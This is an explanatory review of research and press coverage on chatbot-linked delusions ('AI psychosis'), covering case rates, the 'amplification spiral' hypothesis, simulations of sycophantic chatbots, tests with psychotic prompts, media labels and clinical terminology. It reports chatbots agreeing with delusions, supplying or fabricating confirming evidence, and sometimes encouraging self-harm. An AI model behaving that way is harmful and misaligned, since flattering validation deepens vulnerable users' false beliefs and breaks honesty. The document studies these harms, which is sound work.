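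Sharma and colleagues could see only single conversations, so they don't know whether any user had a mental illness or what happened to them later. Their automated ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, and a person might have rated many of the "severe" conversations "moderate".

### Rates that count different things

The percentages in these studies have different units and denominators, so they don't confirm each other just because all are below 0.1%.

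| Source | Rate | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergson and colleagues | 0.013% | Patients with a psychosis diagnosis whose notes describe chatbot use that made it worse | 215,712 patients in mental health care over about 40 months |
| *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* | 0.02% | Patients whose notes link a chatbot to delusions | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients over about 33 months |
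| OpenAI | 0.07% | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | Everyone who used ChatGPT in a given week |
| Sharma and colleagues | 0.076% | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 1.5 million conversations in about a week |
| Sharma and colleagues | 0.048% | Conversations with signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | The same 1.5 million conversations |

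The Vanderbilt rate is a poor estimate of how common the problem is. To be among the 28, a patient had to talk about the chatbot, and a clinician had to write it down in words the search would catch. If clinicians recorded only one case in ten, the true number would be 280 and the rate 0.13%, but nobody knows the real fraction. The rate also leaves out people who never sought treatment.

The denominator lowers the rate further. Bergson and colleagues counted cases only among patients with a psychotic disorder, but divided by everyone in mental health care, including people with conditions such as anxiety. If 5% of the 215,712 patients had a psychotic disorder, the 28 cases would come from about 10,800 people, and the rate would be 0.26%, 20 times higher. The study period also began in December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it includes many months when few patients would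 have been using a chatbot.

The Danish rate for delusions is similar but is weak confirmation because it has the same flaw. Petrova notes that doctors there don't routinely ask patients about chatbots, so the recorded cases are only those where chatbot use happened to come up. Østergaard calls them "the tip of the iceberg".

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) converts this to roughly 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, and adds that nobody can tell whether these people have psychosis or AI-associated delusions.

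The 560,000 are people whose messages contained possible signs of illness, whatever the cause. ChatGPT has so many users that some would be psychotic or manic, and would mention their symptoms to it, even if chatbots had no effect.

False alarms could also make up much of the total. A detection system that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 would flag about 400,000 healthy people a week. Moore and colleagues found false alarms in their own labels. Gemini flagged 133 messages as containing violent thoughts, but two of the researchers read them and found such thoughts in only 82. The team advises caution about any proportion a company calculates this way. However, OpenAI would miss seriously deluded people who write about their delusions in ordinary language.

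Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimate, but one rate is more than five times the other, and they measure different things. A better comparison would need to use the same definition of a case in both groups and estimate how many people would have been ill without a chatbot.

### How a feedback loop might work

Augustin and colleagues call their explanation the "amplification spiral", a phrase they take from people who have been through the experience. They propose that three tendencies of chatbots combine to strengthen a delusion:

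- **Linguistic alignment:** the chatbot picks up the user's words and style.
- **Hyperpersonalized generation:** it produces new material from the user's own ideas and history.
- **Sycophancy:** it agrees with the user and doesn't test the belief against reality.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that "the watchers" have moved in next door. The chatbot starts using the phrase too, which makes it sound like an accepted name for something real. It then connects "the watchers" with the former employer he complained about last week, and tells him that he is right to be concerned. His theory is now more detailed, and the chatbot seems to share it.

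The second tendency goes beyond agreement. Augustin and colleagues cite press reports about the man who had ChatGPT search a food receipt for hidden messages. When his mother got angry that he had switched off their shared printer, the chatbot reportedly called her reaction "disproportionate and aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset", an explanation that simple agreement with him would be unlikely to produce.

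People who already have psychosis may be especially easy for a chatbot to influence. They tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence, which psychologists call the jumping-to-conclusions bias. They may also see intentions behind events where there are none. A chatbot that quickly supplies a confident explanation could make both habits worse.

Some evidence supports each of the three tendencies separately. Augustin and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, in which the chatbot adapted its language strongly to the user's first message while users moved towards the chatbot's style more gradually. But those were ordinary conversations, and nobody has shown that a chatbot that mirrors a patient's language is more likely to worsen a delusion. Augustin and colleagues present the spiral as a hypothesis and acknowledge that it doesn't explain why only a minority of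 users come to harm.

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose a simpler loop, which they call bidirectional belief amplification. A user's suspicion affects the chatbot's reply, which strengthens the suspicion and makes the user's next message more suspicious. Because a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, the earlier messages continue to influence its replies in the same direction. Two members of the team treat patients in Britain and have seen what they consider similar dynamics in people with emerging psychosis or mania.

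The team tested the idea with 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played an employee worried about an incident at work, with varying degrees of paranoia. A second copy played the chatbot, which the researchers told to behave in one of six ways, from reinforcing paranoia to asking questions. The more paranoid one side became, the more paranoid the other became in response.

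Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated user can reveal little about how people think. A language model continues whatever conversation it is given, so two copies of the same model may drift together in a way that a person and a chatbot would not. The experiment is better evidence about the chatbot's behavior, since it shows GPT-4o-mini adapting to a simulated paranoid user when it should have stayed steady. Whether a real patient would become more paranoid in response remains untested.

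There is limited evidence for the popular explanation that people believe chatbots because they see them as human. In one study that Dohnány and colleagues cite, people's beliefs about general knowledge shifted more if they considered the chatbot intelligent, and whether they thought it was conscious mattered less.

### Can flattery mislead a rational person?

If a feedback loop works only on users who reason badly, it should mainly affect people who are already ill. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to test whether it could also mislead a perfectly rational person.

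The simulated user starts out considering two possibilities equally likely, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In each round she tells the chatbot an opinion, and the more she believes something, the more likely she is to say it. The chatbot replies with one piece of evidence, and she adjusts her confidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability.

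In the simulation, vaccines are safe, but each piece of evidence has a 60% chance of pointing towards safety and a 40% chance of pointing towards danger. Each piece that points towards danger therefore multiplies the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5 (60 divided by 40), and each piece that points towards safety divides them by 1.5. She becomes 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous once she has heard 12 more pieces of evidence for danger than for safety. An impartial chatbot, which picks evidence at random, will almost never make her that sure.

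A sycophantic chatbot selects evidence that supports whatever a user has just said, and makes it up if necessary. If she says that vaccines are dangerous, the reply makes her a little more likely to say so again, and she then gets another confirming reply. This happens even though the chatbot isn't trying to persuade her of anything.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users became at least 99% sure of the false answer. Even when one reply in ten was sycophantic, significantly more users became that sure than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that made up evidence at random also misled users, but less often, so sycophancy did harm beyond that of the false statements themselves.

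Preventing the chatbot from making things up helped but didn't solve the problem. In each round the chatbot chooses between two pieces of evidence, and there is a 64% chance that at least one points towards danger. So when the user expresses the false opinion, a chatbot that tells only the truth can still support it nearly two-thirds of the time, compared with 40% if it picked at random.

Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped. She could then judge from its replies how far to trust it. But when between 10% and 50% of the replies were sycophantic, she was still misled more often than by an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery became easier to notice, and she began to ignore it.

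In the simulation, sycophancy is clearly a cause, because the researchers varied it and kept everything else the same. They call the result "delusional spiraling" and link it to "AI-induced psychosis", but their simulated user is only misinformed. She would change her mind if she heard enough honest evidence, whereas a person with a delusion would not. She also has no friends, newspapers or doctor to consult, and no existing illness that the chatbot could make worse.

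The simulation is somewhat relevant to existing illness. Users who began with more confidence in the truth were misled less often, so a person who already leans towards a false belief should be easier to mislead. That fits Girgis's view that chatbots strengthen ideas people already hold. But the result is only about beliefs, and psychosis also involves sleep, mood and the biology of the brain.

### Tests with psychotic messages

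Researchers can test a chatbot without putting patients at risk by sending it messages that a psychotic person might write. Elaine Shen and colleagues, including Girgis, did this with GPT-5 Auto, GPT-4o and the free version of ChatGPT. According to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026), they wrote 79 messages with signs of psychosis, such as suspicion, grandiosity or disorganised thought, and 79 ordinary messages of similar length and wording. Two clinicians then rated how appropriate the 474 replies were.

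All three versions often gave replies that were inappropriate or only partly appropriate. The odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for psychotic messages as for ordinary ones with the free version, and nine times as high with GPT-5 Auto.

The 43-fold increase is in the odds of a bad reply, so bad replies were less than 43 times as common. If 2% of the replies to ordinary messages had fallen short, about 47% of the replies to psychotic messages would have, which is 23 times as many. PsyPost's *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* gives a lower number for the same study, possibly because it uses a different measure.

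The ranking of the three versions is less certain than it looks from these numbers. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (2026) reports that the confidence intervals for their rates of poor replies overlapped, although GPT-5 did better than the free version in a direct comparison. That difference could matter because people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to have low incomes and so to use the free version.

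A reply could be rated poorly for failing to recognize the problem, treat it as urgent or suggest where to get help, even if it didn't reinforce a delusion. The researchers plan to assess these separately. They tested single replies, whereas the reported cases usually involve long conversations. The study therefore shows that ChatGPT often failed to respond as a clinician would want, but it didn't measure how such replies affect a patient over several weeks.

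Newer models may be safer. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations from 2026 in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional ideas. Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy and delusional content in their participants' chats with GPT-5, but had too little data to compare it with GPT-4o. Another test, *DelusionEval*, appeared in August 2026.

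Much of the evidence on amplification comes from the period when GPT-4o was popular, including four-fifths of the chats that Moore and colleagues studied. If later models challenge delusions more often, the risk may have fallen. The older results should not be applied to every chatbot now in use, but one newer model doing better in a simulation does not mean the problem has gone away.

The difference between models also suggests a way to test for amplification. Petrova reports that Østergaard wants controlled experiments on how a chatbot's behaviour affects psychiatric symptoms. Researchers could recruit patients with a psychotic illness who already use chatbots and intend to continue. They could randomly assign half to a version designed to question delusions gently, let the others carry on as before, and have clinicians who don't know the assignments rate everyone's symptoms each month.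 If the first group did better, that would be good evidence that ordinary chatbots had been making the illness worse, although the new version might also have helped in its own right. Relapses are much more common among these patients than first episodes in the general population, so the trial could be far smaller than one of healthy users.

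## How did news reports in March 2026 use the labels?

Many reports used more than one label, sometimes within a few sentences. The Guardian's report on the review, published on 14 March, used "artificial intelligence-induced psychosis", "AI psychosis" and "AI-associated delusions".

A repost on a discussion site, *First major study on 'AI psychosis' suggests chatbots can encourage delusions*, reproduces the opening of the Guardian's report. The Guardian calls the review a summary of existing evidence on "artificial intelligence-induced psychosis", without putting the term in quotation marks or adding "so-called". In the same sentence, it says that chatbots can encourage delusional thinking, "though possibly only" in people already vulnerable to psychotic symptoms. Soon afterwards, it mentions media reports on so-called "AI psychosis" and puts that term in quotation marks. The Guardian therefore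 distanced itself from the vaguer label but used the one that makes a causal claim as if it were a plain description.

The Guardian explained "AI psychosis" as theories about how chatbots might "induce or exacerbate delusions". This is close to the meaning of Morrin's term, "AI-associated delusions", since it mentions only delusions and leaves open whether chatbots cause them.

Morrin's preferred term appeared further down. In the excerpt in Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking*, the Guardian says many researchers doubt that AI could induce delusions in people who weren't already vulnerable. It gives this as Morrin's reason for calling "AI-associated delusions" "perhaps a more agnostic term". The reasoning is a little loose, because someone who thinks chatbots are unlikely to do this has more reason to say "exacerbated" than to choose an agnostic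 term, which suits someone who doesn't know. The Guardian also named itself among the outlets that had used the older phrases, so it printed an objection to its own wording, but only after using that wording at the top.

Copies of the Guardian article circulated under two headlines, with "delusional thinking" in Slashdot's and "AI psychosis" in the repost's. Both wordings may have been on the Guardian's page from the first day, one as the headline and the other as the line beneath it. Guava News' *Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking* (2026), an automated summary dated 14 March, has the "delusional thinking" headline and also the phrase "major study on 'AI psychosis'". The Guardian may instead have changed its headline, but nothing confirms that it did.

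"First major study" is also a generous label for the review, which was a Personal View based on 20 news stories. The Danish search of nearly 54,000 patients' records had already come out in February. Other outlets described other studies in similar terms in March. Fortune called the Danish study one of the first population-based studies of the issue, and a Canadian business site reported that a Stanford study was believed to be the first in-depth study of AI sycophancy and delusion. Each description may be right for its own kind of research, but a reader who saw all three could easily lose track of which study had examined patients.

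### Other reports of the review

Israel National News wrote that Morrin had examined cases of "what he calls 'AI-related psychosis'", which credits him with a label close to the one he was trying to replace. It also said the chatbots appeared to intensify "hallucinations or delusional beliefs". Morrin had avoided the word "psychosis" partly because he saw no evidence that AI caused hallucinations.

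Sim quotes Morrin as saying that in April 2025 "we began to see media reports of individuals having delusions affirmed". The error is clearest in the Israel National News version of this sentence, which describes reports emerging that April of people who experienced hallucinations. The writer may have treated the two words as interchangeable, as many people do.

Sim's report for the Scottish technology site DIGIT has "AI-Associated Delusions" in its headline and explains why Morrin preferred the term. But it says that cases "were only confirmed" in people who were already vulnerable, which news stories can't confirm and the review had left open. Later, Sim writes of a lawyer's "AI psychosis cases" and gives as examples a teenager's suicide and a school shooting, without mentioning a delusion in either. Despite the narrower term in its headline, the article uses the popular label broadly for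 serious harm involving a chatbot.

Digital Watch's *Study warns AI chatbots may reinforce delusional thinking* did not use "AI psychosis". It reported that there is no clear evidence that AI can independently cause psychosis in people without prior vulnerability, which fairly represents the review's position. But it described "AI-associated delusions" as a phrase that "some" had used, as if the term were already in popular use and the review had only investigated it.

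The causal verbs could change within a single report. DigiBanglaTech's *Study Warns AI Chatbots May Reinforce Delusions in Vulnerable Users* (2026) has "reinforce" in its headline, but its first sentence makes the much stronger claim that chatbots may "create" delusions among users. AInauten News' *New study raises concerns about AI chatbots fueling delusional thinking* is instead too reassuring. It says the risk appears concentrated in predisposed people, "not the general population", although this was still an open question.

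### Reports of other studies

Fortune covered the Danish study on 7 March in *Chatbots are ‘constantly validating everything’ even when you’re suicidal* (Gioino, 2026), which discusses worsening delusions and mania. The phrase "AI psychosis" doesn't appear in the body of the article, but the second half of the headline refers to research that "measures how dangerous AI psychosis really is". The study counted notes about several kinds of possible harm, including eating disorders, and didn't measure how dangerous any of them was.

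The article also made the harm look more one-sided than it was. Gioino reported that chatbots had relieved loneliness in "only 32 documented cases" out of nearly 54,000 patient records. The researchers had found possible harm in a similar number of patients from the same records, 38, but the article doesn't give that figure. Gioino also wrote that a very high percentage of cases showed chatbots reinforcing delusions and mania, although delusions were the main problem in only 11 of the 38.

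*Chatbots Can Worsen Delusions and Mania*, an account of the same study on the science site Neuroscience News, did not use "psychosis" in its headline but called the chatbot "a fuel for psychosis" in its summary. Further down, it reported the researchers' statement that they had not documented a direct causal relationship. "Can worsen" is also a causal claim, so the headline is hard to reconcile with that statement.

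Reporters covering the Stanford study of 19 users' chat logs mostly used the researchers' terms. Moore and colleagues use "delusional spirals"; on their project's web page, they put "AI psychosis" in quotation marks and attribute it to "global media and legal discourse". Futurism's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) used "AI-tied delusional spirals", whereas the site had used "ChatGPT-induced psychosis" a year earlier. Jared Moore told Dupré that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals, and the second claim is much weaker than the first.

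The Canadian site The Logic was less careful with the numbers. Patriquin (2026), in *AI chatbots often encourage delusions and self-harm, study finds*, said that chatbots showed signs of delusions in nearly half of their conversations, but the researchers' figure is a share of all messages, including the users' own. The headline's "often" is also hard to defend for self-harm. Moore and colleagues found 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts, and chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of these cases, which is alarming but amounts to about seven replies.

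The Financial Times ran the story on 18 March under the headline *AI chatbots often validate delusions and suicidal thoughts, study finds*. In this headline, "validate" covers both agreeing that a delusion is true and acknowledging that someone is in pain, which therapists call validating feelings. Moore and colleagues count such acknowledgement as an appropriate response to suicidal thoughts, and found it in 66.2% of cases.

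Singh's *AI chatbots may mirror users' delusions in conversations, shows study* relayed the Financial Times report for India's Business Standard. "Mirror" is a cautious verb because it doesn't imply that chatbots add to delusions, but the article's first sentence says they may "strengthen" such beliefs. Singh also wrote that chatbots supported harmful actions in about 10% of their replies to violent ideas, while Patriquin put this at a third. The researchers' web page gives a third for violence and about 10% for self-harm, so Singh may have used the self-harm figure.

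The strongest causal claim came from an automated entry in the OECD's incident database, *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026), which stated that the use of AI had "directly led to" psychological harm. The Stanford study had no comparison group, so it couldn't establish that. A notice on the page warns readers not to treat such entries as the OECD's official views.

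At the end of March, Sky News reported on the study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Stephen (2026) quotes the report as describing cases of "what some are calling 'AI psychosis'" and what researchers call "reality distortion". The researchers' category is broader, since it also includes replies that only misinform a user. Stephen also mentions a Guardian feature of 26 March about people whose lives were "wrecked by delusion". The Guardian had therefore published "AI-induced psychosis" in one article and plain "delusion" in the headline of another within two weeks.

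MIT Technology Review made the causal question itself the subject of an article that month, asking whether AI causes delusions or amplifies them.

| Report | Study | Label in headline | Label in text | Causal verbs | Vulnerability | Morrin's term? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | Lancet Psychiatry review | "Delusional thinking" | "AI-induced psychosis", "AI psychosis" | Fuel, encourage | Possibly only vulnerable people | Yes |
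| Sim (undated) | Lancet Psychiatry review | "AI-associated delusions" | "AI psychosis" | Encourage, amplify | Only vulnerable people | Yes |
| Digital Watch (undated) | Lancet Psychiatry review | "Delusional thinking" | "AI-associated delusions" | Reinforce, amplify | Particularly vulnerable people | Yes |
| Gioino | Danish patient records | "AI psychosis" | Delusions and mania | Worsen, amplify | People with mental illness | No |
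| Patriquin | Stanford chat logs | "Delusions" | Delusions | Encourage | "Potentially vulnerable people" | No |
| Singh | Stanford chat logs | "Delusions" | Delusional thinking | Mirror, strengthen | "Vulnerable users" | No |

These six reports are a small, hand-picked sample, so they can't show how often the press used each label. The last three covered research by other groups, so their writers had no particular reason to mention Morrin's term. The strongest claims about cause in these reports are in the labels. All six reports mention vulnerability in some form, and none of the verbs listed means that a chatbot created an illness from nothing.

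The popular label also appeared in tags and web addresses, which readers seldom notice. These help people find an article when they search for a phrase they have heard. Futurism tagged Dupré's article "ai psychosis", although her headline had only "delusional". The Logic's web address for Patriquin's article contains "psychosis", and the Guardian's address for its report on the review ends in "ai-chatbots-psychosis".

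A familiar phrase can also help someone who is worried about a friend. In 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'*, a man called David describes a friend who thought he and ChatGPT had found a critical flaw in physics. David had no name for what was happening until he heard people talk about "AI psychosis". The phrase helped him recognize the pattern without a diagnosis, and he might never have come across "AI-associated delusions".

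The labels also differ within an article by López González for the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The headline uses "AI psychosis", but the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre says in the article that "AI-associated psychosis" is the better term.

### The press as source and audience

The review's evidence came from news stories, and the press then reported the review as a finding about "AI psychosis". Many newspapers had picked up the label from social media. In August 2025 The Philadelphia Inquirer described viral reports of people losing touch with reality, "with posts labeling them examples of 'AI psychosis'". Journalists investigated some of these stories, and Morrin's group collected some of the published cases for its preprint and its review, both of which the press covered.

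A case can seem better documented when a study draws on a news report about it and the press then covers the study, even though no evidence has been added. Someone who read about a man's cosmic mission in 2025, and about a "major study" of such cases in 2026, might think that scientists had checked the first story, when the researchers could have been reading the same article. The Guardian did say that Morrin had analysed media reports, but its phrase "existing evidence" could lead readers to expect something more. One Slashdot reader objected that Morrin was "surveying a biased sample from an already biased source". Another replied that the paper was meant to start a conversation and find out whether there was something to look into.

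News stories can suggest questions for doctors to ask, but they are a poor basis for judging whether cases are becoming more common. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) quotes the preprint's prediction that the number of cases was "only set to rise", given ChatGPT's 5.24 billion visits in May 2025. But if researchers find cases through the news, their count will also rise when editors become more interested in the subject. Scientific American went further, citing the growing number of media reports as a reason to think such experiences "might not be uncommon".

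According to the Guardian passage on Slashdot, Morrin and a colleague had already noticed patients who used chatbots and had their delusional beliefs validated. This gave them a reason, independent of the news, to take the news stories seriously. The number of these patients isn't known, and they weren't among the 20 cases.

The Stanford study had direct evidence from chat logs, but a similar problem with who took part. Patriquin reports that the Human Line Project, a Quebec support group for people harmed by chatbots, referred 12 of the 19 participants. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, welcomed the results as the first study to show what the group had experienced "writ large". Because so many participants came through the group, the study can't independently confirm that their experiences are typical, though it documents them in detail. Singh reports a related objection from OpenAI, that the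 researchers had selected people who reported harm and that the results didn't reflect typical use.

The Danish researchers searched hospital records partly to avoid this dependence on the press. In their abstract, which Neuroscience News reproduces, they write that almost all reports of harm had come from news media or online forums, and that readers should keep the limits of those sources in mind. Hospital notes also have limits, but doctors wrote them for another purpose and no editor selected them for being newsworthy.

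### Overstatement and early warning

The Guardian reported that some scientists complained that the media overstate the idea that AI causes psychosis. (Sim's version attributes this view to Morrin.) Morrin credited reporters with noticing the cases before the journals did. When the preprint came out in 2025, The Independent quoted him as saying that "some public commentary has veered into moral panic territory", though he also called chatbot psychosis a "genuine phenomenon".

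The complaint and the credit are compatible because journalists can find a case without being able to explain it. A journalist can interview a family within days and publish the chat log that week. Doctors writing a case report need the patient's consent and often months of follow-up, and the journal then has to review the report. But journalists who publish that quickly usually do so before anyone knows whether the person had an earlier illness, had taken drugs or would recover.

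Journalists also had time to learn about the dispute over the word "psychosis". In August 2025, seven months before the Guardian's article, TIME (2025) reported that a King's College London professor thought the word might be a misnomer. By March 2026, a reporter could have kept "AI psychosis" as the phrase readers knew, said once that it isn't a diagnosis, and left out "induced".

Press coverage can help clinicians a good deal. A newspaper article prompted Østergaard's Danish patient to come forward. Without it, one of the best-documented clinical cases might have been known only as a manic episode with a passing mention of a chatbot.

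## Which terms have clinicians used since, and what depends on the choice?

Clinicians have not settled on a term. Since March 2026 they have published papers on "AI psychosis", "AI-induced psychosis", "AI-associated delusions" and "AI-mediated delusions", and some writers use several of these in one article.

Morrin and colleagues still used their own term in their August 2026 paper, writing of the cases "which we have termed" AI-associated delusions. But the paper's keywords include "AI psychosis" and not "AI-associated delusions", presumably because the group expects people to search for the popular phrase.

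Bergson and colleagues used "artificial intelligence psychosis" in the title of their October paper on the Vanderbilt records. The preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, had a bolder subtitle, which included the phrase "evidence of the new clinical phenomenon". In its abstract, they called AI psychosis "an infrequent but real phenomenon". "Real" is fair if it means that doctors see patients whose psychosis seems linked to a chatbot, but "new" is harder to defend because most of those patients seemed to have an existing illness that the chatbot made worse.

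Psychiatric News reported the study on the day it came out, using "AI psychosis" in the headline, "AI-induced psychosis" in the first sentence and "AI-related psychotic delusions" for the patients with no record of chatbot use. It also linked to a special report with "AI-Induced Psychosis" in its title, so it may have used "induced" more out of habit than as a judgement about these patients.

Several terms are older than the review. In *Chatbot psychosis*, a February 2026 editorial for *The British Journal of Psychiatry*, Kumari and Otermans wrote that the phenomenon was "no longer just a hypothesis", but asked for research into what might "cause or contribute to" it. "Chatbot" is more exact than "AI". Bokhari and colleagues, who write of "AI-mediated delusions", include recommendation algorithms as well as chatbots and programs that generate images or sound. A man who believes that a video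 app picks clips to harass him has a delusion about AI, even if he has never used a chatbot.

Joseph Pierre's group in San Francisco chose "AI-associated psychosis" because, as Karthik Sarma told UCSF (2026), "we don't really know what the relationship is" between the psychosis and the chatbot. Hudon and Stip kept "AI psychosis", but only as a description, because they wanted to distinguish chatbot cases from older delusions about technology without adding an illness to the diagnostic manuals. Eight weeks later, Hudon (2026) called the term "an emerging shorthand" in *Reports of 'AI psychosis' in patients are emerging*.

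Two papers from June 2026 also used familiar terms. Tong and colleagues kept "AI-induced psychosis" partly for continuity with earlier papers, and expect better terms to replace it. Olisaeloka and colleagues begin with "induced or -associated psychosis" and shorten both to "AI psychosis". The shorter term is convenient, but it doesn't distinguish psychosis caused by AI from psychosis only associated with it.

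| Term | Who has used it | Symptoms covered | What it implies about cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-associated delusions | Morrin and colleagues | Delusions | Nothing |
| AI-associated psychosis | Pierre and colleagues | Any psychotic symptom | Nothing |
| AI psychosis | Bergson and colleagues, Hudon and Stip, Olisaeloka and colleagues | Any psychotic symptom, though some writers mean mainly delusions | Nothing explicit, but many readers assume a cause |
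| Chatbot psychosis | Kumari and Otermans | Any psychotic symptom | The same as "AI psychosis" |
| AI-induced psychosis | Tong and colleagues, Psychiatric News | Any psychotic symptom | AI set off the episode |
| AI-mediated delusions | Bokhari and colleagues | Delusions | AI played some part |

Psychologists have also been inconsistent. *Understanding “AI psychosis”*, a September 2026 magazine article from the American Psychological Association, uses the popular term in its headline, in quotation marks. The summary beneath the headline refers to "AI-induced psychological harm", which could include loneliness or dependence without psychosis.

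### Counting cases

The Vanderbilt records show how much a count can depend on the definition. Of the 73 patients Bergson and colleagues studied, 28 had chatbot-linked psychosis, 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot without harm.

Bergson and colleagues counted only the first 28 as AI psychosis. A researcher who took "AI-associated delusions" in its everyday sense could reasonably add the 28 with delusions about AI, which would double the total. A researcher who took "AI-induced psychosis" literally would count only the three patients in whom the chatbot seemed to bring on new symptoms.

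| What counts as a case | Patients | Share of all 215,712 patients | Share in a first episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot seemed to bring on new symptoms | 3 | 0.0014% | Unknown |
| Notes link chatbot use to the psychosis | 28 | 0.013% | 61% |
| As above, plus delusions about AI with no recorded chatbot use | 56 | 0.026% | 45% |
| As above, plus chatbot use without apparent harm | 73 | 0.034% | 38% |

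The last row roughly matches John Torous's complaint that any case involving AI gets the label, though it isn't defensible as a count of illness.

The study's main findings also depend on the definition. Most of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, as the Psychiatric News headline reported, but most of the 56 were not. The chatbot's usual role changes too. It was an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases (64%). The other 28 patients had delusions about AI, so AI would count as the object of the delusion in all of them. In the combined group, AI would be the object in 34 cases (61%) and an amplifier in only 18 (32%). A newspaper could then accurately report that most people with "AI psychosis" have been psychotic before, and that most have delusions about AI.

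The division between the two groups of 28 is also uncertain, because some patients with no recorded use may have talked to chatbots regularly without telling anyone.

Choosing between "psychosis" and "delusions" also affects which patients' records a researcher keeps. The Vanderbilt team discarded a patient's record if the primary diagnosis did not include psychosis. That rule might exclude an elderly woman with dementia who came to believe, with a chatbot's encouragement, that her daughter was an impostor, although she would have an AI-associated delusion. A patient whose only symptom was hearing voices could count as having AI psychosis but not AI-associated delusions. The two groups would overlap, but there is no simple way to convert a count of one into a count of the other.

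An agreed term would make cases easier to find. No diagnostic code exists for them, so researchers search doctors' notes for words such as "AI" and "ChatGPT". According to the preprint of the Vanderbilt study, "ChatGPT" was the matching keyword for 15 of the 28 patients (53.6%). A team that searched for that word alone might have missed the other 13. If every doctor wrote "AI psychosis", a search would take minutes, but the count would rise whenever the phrase became more fashionable among doctors. Asking every patient a standard question about chatbot use and recording the answer would avoid both problems.

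### Diagnosis and treatment

A doctor who writes "AI psychosis" still has to find out which illness the patient has, because the treatments differ. Morrin and colleagues report that early cases included people with Parkinson's disease who were taking dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate the brain chemical dopamine. These drugs can cause delusions and compulsive behaviour on their own.

Suppose a man with Parkinson's starts a dopamine agonist, and two months later he is up every night with ChatGPT, designing a company he believes will end all wars. A doctor who thinks of this as AI psychosis would naturally take away the chatbot, while one who looked at his prescriptions first would review the dose, which might help with both the delusion and the sleeplessness. Morrin and colleagues suggest that doctors ask about AI use whenever they adjust the dose of a dopamine agonist or a stimulant.

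Because Shah and Morrin gave their patient a fuller diagnosis, a manic episode brought on by drugs, his care went beyond a ban on ChatGPT. He was also treated for mania, stayed off psychedelics after discharge and planned to get help with his drug use and gambling. A team that blamed the chatbot might have stopped at the ban. Shah and Morrin also note that only long-term follow-up could confirm bipolar disorder, by showing whether he had further episodes without taking drugs. A patient who believes that a chatbot caused everything has less reason to attend follow-up appointments.

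Pierre and colleagues used "AI-associated psychosis" in the title of their report, but the hospital discharged their patient with a diagnosis of "unspecified psychosis" and a note to rule out bipolar disorder. That open question mattered for her treatment because her psychiatrist restarted her antidepressant after she went home, and antidepressants can set off mania in people with bipolar disorder. The term "AI-associated psychosis" doesn't help a doctor decide whether to restart an antidepressant, but it does no harm if it is used alongside the diagnosis.

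A well-known label can improve care by reminding doctors to ask about AI use. Staff in the Danish emergency department heard their patient say "ChatGPT" but did not follow it up. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that psychiatrists should assess how, and how much, patients use AI, and check again regularly. She suggests first acknowledging what the patient is going through, so that the patient begins to rely on clinicians and family to make sense of it.

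Torous told the Harvard Gazette that the risks include having conversations thousands of messages long, believing that the chatbot is sentient and perhaps talking to it by voice. Recording these details is more useful than writing "AI psychosis" in the notes, which could mean any or none of them. If the details are dated, the next doctor also has something to compare.

The case for keeping the word "psychosis" in clinics is that it sounds urgent. Morrin and colleagues recommend standard psychosis treatment for people with acute delusions. They are less sure how to help people whose beliefs are drifting but who are not deluded. They suggest that these people use chatbots less at night, choose settings that make the chatbot disagree more, and check new beliefs with other people. A family that hears only about "delusions linked to a chatbot" might try those measures on someone who needs a hospital.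 But a person with a mild preoccupation might avoid a doctor who seems likely to call them psychotic.

### Lawsuits

Jacob Irwin, a cybersecurity worker from Wisconsin, is suing OpenAI after becoming convinced that he had discovered a way to travel faster than light. Sources use different terms for his case. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), his lawyers allege that he experienced "AI-related delusional disorder", and one heading refers to "ChatGPT-Induced Delusions". Tech Justice Law's web page about the case, *Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, uses "AI delusional disorder", the name James MacCabe proposed. The headline of Steakin's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* (2025) uses the broader word "psychosis". According to the complaint, his psychiatrist diagnosed "Brief Psychotic Disorder,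 likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions".

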